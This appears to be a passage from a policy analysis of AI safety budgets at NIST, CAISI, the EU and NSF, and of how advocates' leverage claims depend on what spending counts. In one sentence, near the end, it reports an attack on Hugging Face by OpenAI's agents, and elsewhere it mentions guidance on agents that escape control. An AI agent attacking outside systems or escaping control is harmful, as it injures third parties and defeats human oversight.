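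Spending fell €600 million short, which the auditors attributed to Horizon Europe's late start in 2021. The shortfall was about 66 times the value of the AI Office's safety tender. The tender's roughly €3 million a year is 0.3 per cent of the later target of €1 billion a year, and its catastrophic-risk lots are about 0.2 per cent. These percentages compare a contract's estimated value with a target, not with actual spending, and they leave out any relevant Horizon projects.

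The auditors also criticised a lack of checks on projects after they ended. This matters for "trustworthy AI" because a research team may promise general methods for safer models and deliver a tool for one industry. The Commission could fix much of this cheaply by having officials record each project's main purpose at signing and again when the final report arrives.

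## What loose labels do to leverage claims

An advocacy group that spends $1 million and helps to win $50 million of public money can tell its donors that each dollar they gave brought in $50. This leverage claim can be accurate for money labelled AI safety but badly overstate how much goes towards reducing catastrophic risk. For NIST's AI budget, the leverage of a hypothetical $1 million campaign could be anywhere from 55 to 1 down to zero, depending on which spending is counted.

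### The ratio and its corrections

In its simplest form, leverage is the public money moved, divided by the cost of the advocacy:

leverage = M / C

An audit supplies two corrections, one for work that isn't new and one for work that isn't about catastrophic risk:

corrected leverage = (M × n × s) / C

- M is the public money credited to the advocacy, in one currency and for a stated period.
- n is the fraction of M that pays for new work. Old work counts as zero, whether it kept its heading or got a new one.
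- s is the strict share of that new work.
- C is the full cost of the advocacy, including what coalition partners spent and what failed campaigns cost. A group that runs four $1 million campaigns and wins one has spent $4 million on its success.

Both formulas assume that the government would not have spent the money without the advocacy, and project records cannot show whether that is true. If advocacy was only one of several causes, the true ratio is lower than either formula gives.

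### A $1 million campaign for NIST's AI money

Suppose a campaign for AI funding at NIST cost $1 million. The next table uses the fiscal 2026 figures from the NIST chapter and assumes that half of CAISI's money pays for catastrophic-risk work.

| Money counted | Leverage, with credit for the whole sum | Leverage, with credit for the rise since 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's AI work | 55 to 1 | 5 to 1 |
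| CAISI only | 10 to 1 | 0 |
| Catastrophic-risk work at CAISI | 5 to 1 | 0 |

The $55 million figure comes from the appropriations committees' minimum for AI. NIST's AI appropriation rose from $51 million to $56 million, so only about $5 million was new, and none of that increase seems to have gone to CAISI. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that the unit's $10 million in 2026 equalled what it received in the previous two fiscal years. That could mean $10 million for both years together, but Public Knowledge's *FY26 NIST Funding Coalition Letter House* (2025) notes that the 2025 funding law extended the 2024 funding structure, which suggests $10 million in each.

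The zeros are slightly uncertain because NIST later gave CAISI's base as $11 million. If the extra $1 million was a real increase, the last column would show 1 to 1 for CAISI and 0.5 to 1 for catastrophic-risk work. The rest of the rise went to AI work outside CAISI, where none of the projects coded earlier has catastrophic risk as its main purpose.

NIST's obligations for AI were due to rise by about $32 million in 2026. Using that figure would give a more impressive leverage ratio of 32 to 1, but most of the rise reflects delays in committing earlier money.

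### When Congress prevents a cut

Last year's budget is a poor baseline if the money was about to be cut. In its request for fiscal 2026, NIST (2025) proposed cutting its research programme by $150 million, or about 17.5 per cent of the laboratory budget. If the AI line had been cut by the same percentage, it would have fallen to about $42 million. It received $56 million, which is $14 million more, so the campaign's leverage would be 14 to 1.

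A campaign for NIST as a whole could claim far more leverage. Congress gave NIST's laboratories $843.9 million, about $137 million more than the request implied, so a $1 million campaign could claim a ratio of 137 to 1. Nearly all of that money pays for research on subjects other than AI safety.

The AI budget line might have escaped the cut anyway. A year later the same administration asked for more AI money while proposing to cut most of NIST's other research, so it may well have meant to protect AI in 2026 too. The AI figure in the 2026 request would be a better baseline than the assumption of an equal cut.

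It's also doubtful that Congress would ever have accepted the cuts. MeriTalk's *Congress Unveils $180B ‘Minibus’ Funding Deal* describes a bill that largely rejected the cuts the White House proposed across many agencies, including one of 47 per cent to NASA's science budget. The Senate Appropriations Committee summary reports the same for NSF, which the White House wanted to cut by 57 per cent. AI advocates are very unlikely to have saved NASA's planetary missions, so Congress was probably resisting cuts to science in general. Federal Budget IQ forecast this as soon as the request came out, and such a forecast is a better baseline than a request that few people expected to pass.

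### Splitting a rise in spending

The NIST example does not show relabelling, because the AI line kept its heading. In a hypothetical case, a government's "AI safety" budget rises from $40 million to $100 million after advocates spend $2 million.

| Part of the rise | $ million | Leverage |
|---|---|---|
| New catastrophic-risk work | 12 | 6 to 1 |
| New work with another main purpose | 18 | 9 to 1 |
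| Old work moved under the label | 30 | 15 to 1 |
| Total | 60 | 30 to 1 |

In the formula, M is $60 million, n is 0.5 and s is 0.4, so corrected leverage is 6 to 1. The advocates could truthfully say that the safety budget rose by thirty times what they spent, but a donor who cares about catastrophic risk got a fifth of that leverage.

The strict share has to be calculated from the new work alone, because the share for the whole budget can be quite different. Suppose the original $40 million included $4 million of catastrophic-risk work, and the relabelled $30 million included $6 million. The full $100 million budget then has a strict share of 22 per cent. Applying that share to the $30 million of new work gives $6.6 million and a leverage of 3.3 to 1, just over half the right answer. The same method can also overstate leverage, if a government moves an existing weapons-testing team under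 the safety label and spends all its new money on something else.

An auditor can separate new work from old by looking for each project in this year's labelled budget under any heading in last year's. Staff are harder to follow. NIST's AI line went from 81 posts in 2025 to 93 in 2026, while its research account as a whole lost 225 posts. The published tables do not show whether the 12 extra AI posts went to new hires or to people who moved from another programme and kept doing much the same work.

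### What advocates and funders have claimed

Advocates claim less about this money than the arithmetic above might suggest. In January 2026, after the House passed the 2026 funding bill, MacKenzie wrote a press release for Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy nonprofit. In April, ARI (2026) and 25 other organisations wrote to House appropriators to ask for more money in 2027. Neither document includes a leverage ratio or the cost of the advocacy.

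Both get the wording of the appropriation slightly wrong:

| Document | NIST's AI work | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Committees' explanatory statement | "no less than" $55 million | "up to" $10 million |
| ARI press release | "up to $55 million" | Not mentioned |
| April letter | $55 million | "$10 million allocated" |

ARI's release presents a minimum as a maximum, which makes ARI's success look smaller. The letter has the opposite effect for CAISI because it presents a maximum as a fixed sum. It also dates the appropriation to "last year", although the bill became law three months before the letter, so a reader could easily record the $55 million under 2025 by mistake.

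The larger problem is using NIST's total funding to calculate leverage. MacKenzie reports that this funding rose from $1.16 billion to $1.85 billion, but figures from Gates and Szakal show that 96 per cent of the increase was for projects requested by individual members of Congress. Without those projects, funding rose from $1,157.0 million to $1,183.9 million. A $1 million campaign credited with the increase would have a leverage of 690 to 1 with the projects included and 27 to 1 without them, and even the $27 million was no gain for research.

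In the release, ARI also welcomes $30 million for a shared AI computing programme and a 25 per cent rise, or about $47 million, for the bureau that enforces export controls. Adding these to NIST's increase would give a total of about $767 million. ARI doesn't add them, but a reader looking for a total easily could.

### Evidence of influence

MacKenzie notes that ARI led a coalition letter on NIST funding in 2025. He does not say the letter caused the increase, though a reader may well infer it from where he puts the sentence.

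The explanatory statement gives CAISI money "to advance AI research, standards, and testing", and the same words appear in the copy of a 2025 coalition letter that Public Knowledge published. This overlap does not show that the letter influenced the statement, because the words appear in a footnote describing NIST's own budget request from March 2024. The committees could have taken the phrase from NIST, or from their own earlier documents, without reading the letter.

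According to that footnote, NIST had asked for an extra $47.7 million for AI research, standards and testing. Two years later, its AI appropriation rose by about a tenth of that amount.

The April 2026 letter raises a different problem, how to divide the credit among its 26 signatories. They include the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and FAR.AI, which work on catastrophic risk, alongside the software company Workday and an industry association. If every signatory of such a letter took full credit for a $5 million rise, their claims would add up to $130 million, and a group that spent $20,000 could report a leverage of 250 to 1. Either the whole coalition's costs should go into C, or each member should claim only a share of M.

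The letter argues for the money on the grounds of innovation, public trust and American leadership. It refers generally to measuring "potential risks" but does not mention weapons, large cyberattacks or loss of control. This suggests what the signatories thought would persuade the committee, but only NIST's projects can show what the spending is for.

It is too early to measure any effect on the 2027 budget because Congress has not yet passed the bill that funds NIST. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* would give NIST $1.1 billion, about $246 million more than the administration requested and about $747 million less than NIST received in 2026. If the figure leaves out members' own projects, the cut from 2026 is about $84 million. An advocate could describe the same bill as a large victory or a defeat.

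### Comparing national institutes

The Center for AI Policy's *The US Has Committed to Spend Far Less Than Peers* (2024) argued that the US AI Safety Institute had too little money. It found that the United States had announced at most $10 million for 2024 and 2025, less than Britain, the EU, Canada or Singapore. The group does not claim that its advocacy affected any funding, and it credits the point to Haley Stevens, a member of Congress.

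Its headline comparison uses announced totals that cover different numbers of years. Canada's C$50 million was worth about US$37 million at the time, nearly four times the American sum. But it covered five years, so it came to roughly US$7 million a year, less than the $10 million a year the American institute turned out to receive. The British settlement of £240 million is easy to misread in the same way, since it was a small cut in annual terms.

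The Center for AI Policy warned that the figures were not directly comparable, and it conceded that American funding was "middling at best" on an annual basis, a much weaker claim than the one in the title. It also disclosed in its notes that it had assumed a five-year term for the EU because it could not find the actual one. If the real term was three years, the EU's annual figure would be two-thirds higher.

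Even with the sums annualised, the group's comparison of public spending on safety institutes with private investment in AI leaves out whatever companies spend on safety themselves. It also treats all institute budgets as equivalent, although an institute that mainly enforces the law and one that mainly tests models for weapons knowledge can spend very different shares of their budgets on AI safety in the strict sense.

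Advocates can later use comparisons like this to support leverage claims. If Congress raised CAISI's budget, an advocate could claim credit for closing the gap, which is much wider in totals than in annual figures.

### Funders and proposed laws

Open Philanthropy makes no claim about leverage for its $5 million grant to NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme, which totals $20 million. The ratio of other funding to the grant is 3 to 1. Someone who claimed 4 to 1 would be counting the grant itself as money it moved.

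The strict share in the programme's first round was between zero and 14 per cent. If the whole programme resembled that round, the corrected ratio would be between zero and 0.4 to 1. The broad share, 36 to 42 per cent, would give a little over 1 to 1. Both estimates assume that NSF would not have spent its $15 million on similar research anyway. Open Philanthropy was also paying for research directly, so the grant could be good even without leverage.

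Bills can inflate leverage claims. The House bill that would write CAISI into law would authorise $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, told a hearing in July 2026 that the unit would eventually need about $100 million, a sum he had proposed in an amendment and then withdrawn. A campaign that cost $1 million could cite either figure, although the bill would not appropriate any money.

The hearing also shows how hard it is to assign credit. According to FedScoop, Obernolte justified the money by citing the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which OpenAI had disclosed that week. If Congress raises CAISI's budget, the incident may have done more to persuade it than any advocate, though advocates may also have helped by having a bill ready when the incident happened.

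To compare ARI with other charities, a charity evaluator would therefore have to calculate the ratio itself. It would need ARI's costs, a defensible baseline and a list of the projects the money paid for. It would also need some evidence that ARI's work caused the funding, such as a committee aide's account of why a sum changed between drafts.

### Staff, access and standards

Advocates can fairly reply that the corrected ratio is too narrow. A government may start with a broad programme because that is what the legislature will pass. The programme hires people who can test models and negotiates access to those models, and when a dangerous capability appears, officials can assign those people to it. On this view, money spent today on measuring ordinary errors partly pays for being ready to respond to dangerous capabilities.

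Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the July hearing that the government struggles to recruit testing experts because they can earn far more in private companies. If skilled people are the bottleneck, an existing team is worth more than its salaries. NIST's AI line paid for the equivalent of 67 full-time staff in 2025 and 82 in 2026. CAISI also drew on its experience testing models when it helped write the October guidance on agents that escape control.

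The reply can go into the calculation. Let q be the fraction of new work on other subjects that later turns into catastrophic-risk work. In the invented example, $18 million of new work had another main purpose, so corrected leverage becomes:

(12 + 18q) / 2

If q is 0.1, leverage rises from 6 to 6.9. If every dollar is eventually redirected, leverage rises to 15. It can't reach the advertised 30, because the government already employed the people who do the relabelled work and could have redirected them without any advocacy.

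As far as the sources used here show, nobody has published an estimate of q for an AI budget, but it can be measured after the fact. Staff lists could show how many people hired for general testing later worked on weapons or loss of control. Agreements with developers would show whether access negotiated for one kind of test was later used for another. The best evidence would be a comparison of how long a government with a general testing team and a government without one took to test for a new danger.

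Capacity can also move away from catastrophic risk. In slides from March 2026, NIST (2026) gave CAISI five focus areas: spreading AI through the American economy, encouraging its adoption abroad, tracking competition with China, secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries. The list does not include weapons or loss of control. Anyone who supported the unit in 2024 for its readiness would have to take this shift into account too. If experts come for short "tours of duty", as Kratsios suggested, they may also leave before anyone needs their skills.

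The case for standards is similar. A general procedure for testing AI could later become part of strict requirements, for example if a law obliged developers to use it when checking whether their systems could help with biological weapons. The April letter calls standards and test methods prerequisites for effective federal governance of AI and cites the "widespread adoption" of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework.

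Adoption alone is weak evidence, because a company can use the framework only to check a hiring tool for bias. Better evidence would be a regulation or procurement contract that cites a NIST standard and requires a test for one of the three routes to catastrophe. An auditor could then put part of that standard's cost in the strict share. Without that requirement, the cost belongs in the broad share at most.

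### When leverage is understated

Loose labels can also hide successes. A coder who judged NIST's 2027 request for CAISI by its language of innovation and dominance would count none of the $11 million for rapid testing as safety spending. If Congress provided the money and half of it went to tests for weapons and large attacks, a $1 million campaign would have leverage of 5.5 to 1, but the coder would have recorded zero.

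A name change can even make leverage look negative. The Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* announced a "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science" centre in place of the AI Safety Institute. A campaign to protect the institute would then have looked like a complete failure, although the unit's funding did not change.

A program's work can change along with its name. FedScoop's *A federal AI consortium reemerges with a new name* reports that NIST's renamed consortium was to keep some of its earlier work, so an auditor would have to compare its projects before and after the renaming.

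Advocates may have good reason to avoid the word "safety" themselves. An administration that wants to win a race with China is more likely to fund a "national security" test than a "safety" test, even if the questions are identical. A campaign that helps keep the tests going under the new heading has had a real effect, but its own letters will show little sign of it. Confidential meeting notes might show what the advocates were asking for, although they would be easy to write up favourably afterwards.

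Some successes barely affect public budgets. An advocate who helped strengthen companies' duties under the EU's AI Act could have caused a great deal of testing while moving almost no public money. Work in classified budgets is also missing from public figures. If the NSA used its own funds to test whether models can carry out large cyberattacks, M would be zero in any outside calculation, even if advocates had brought the tests about.
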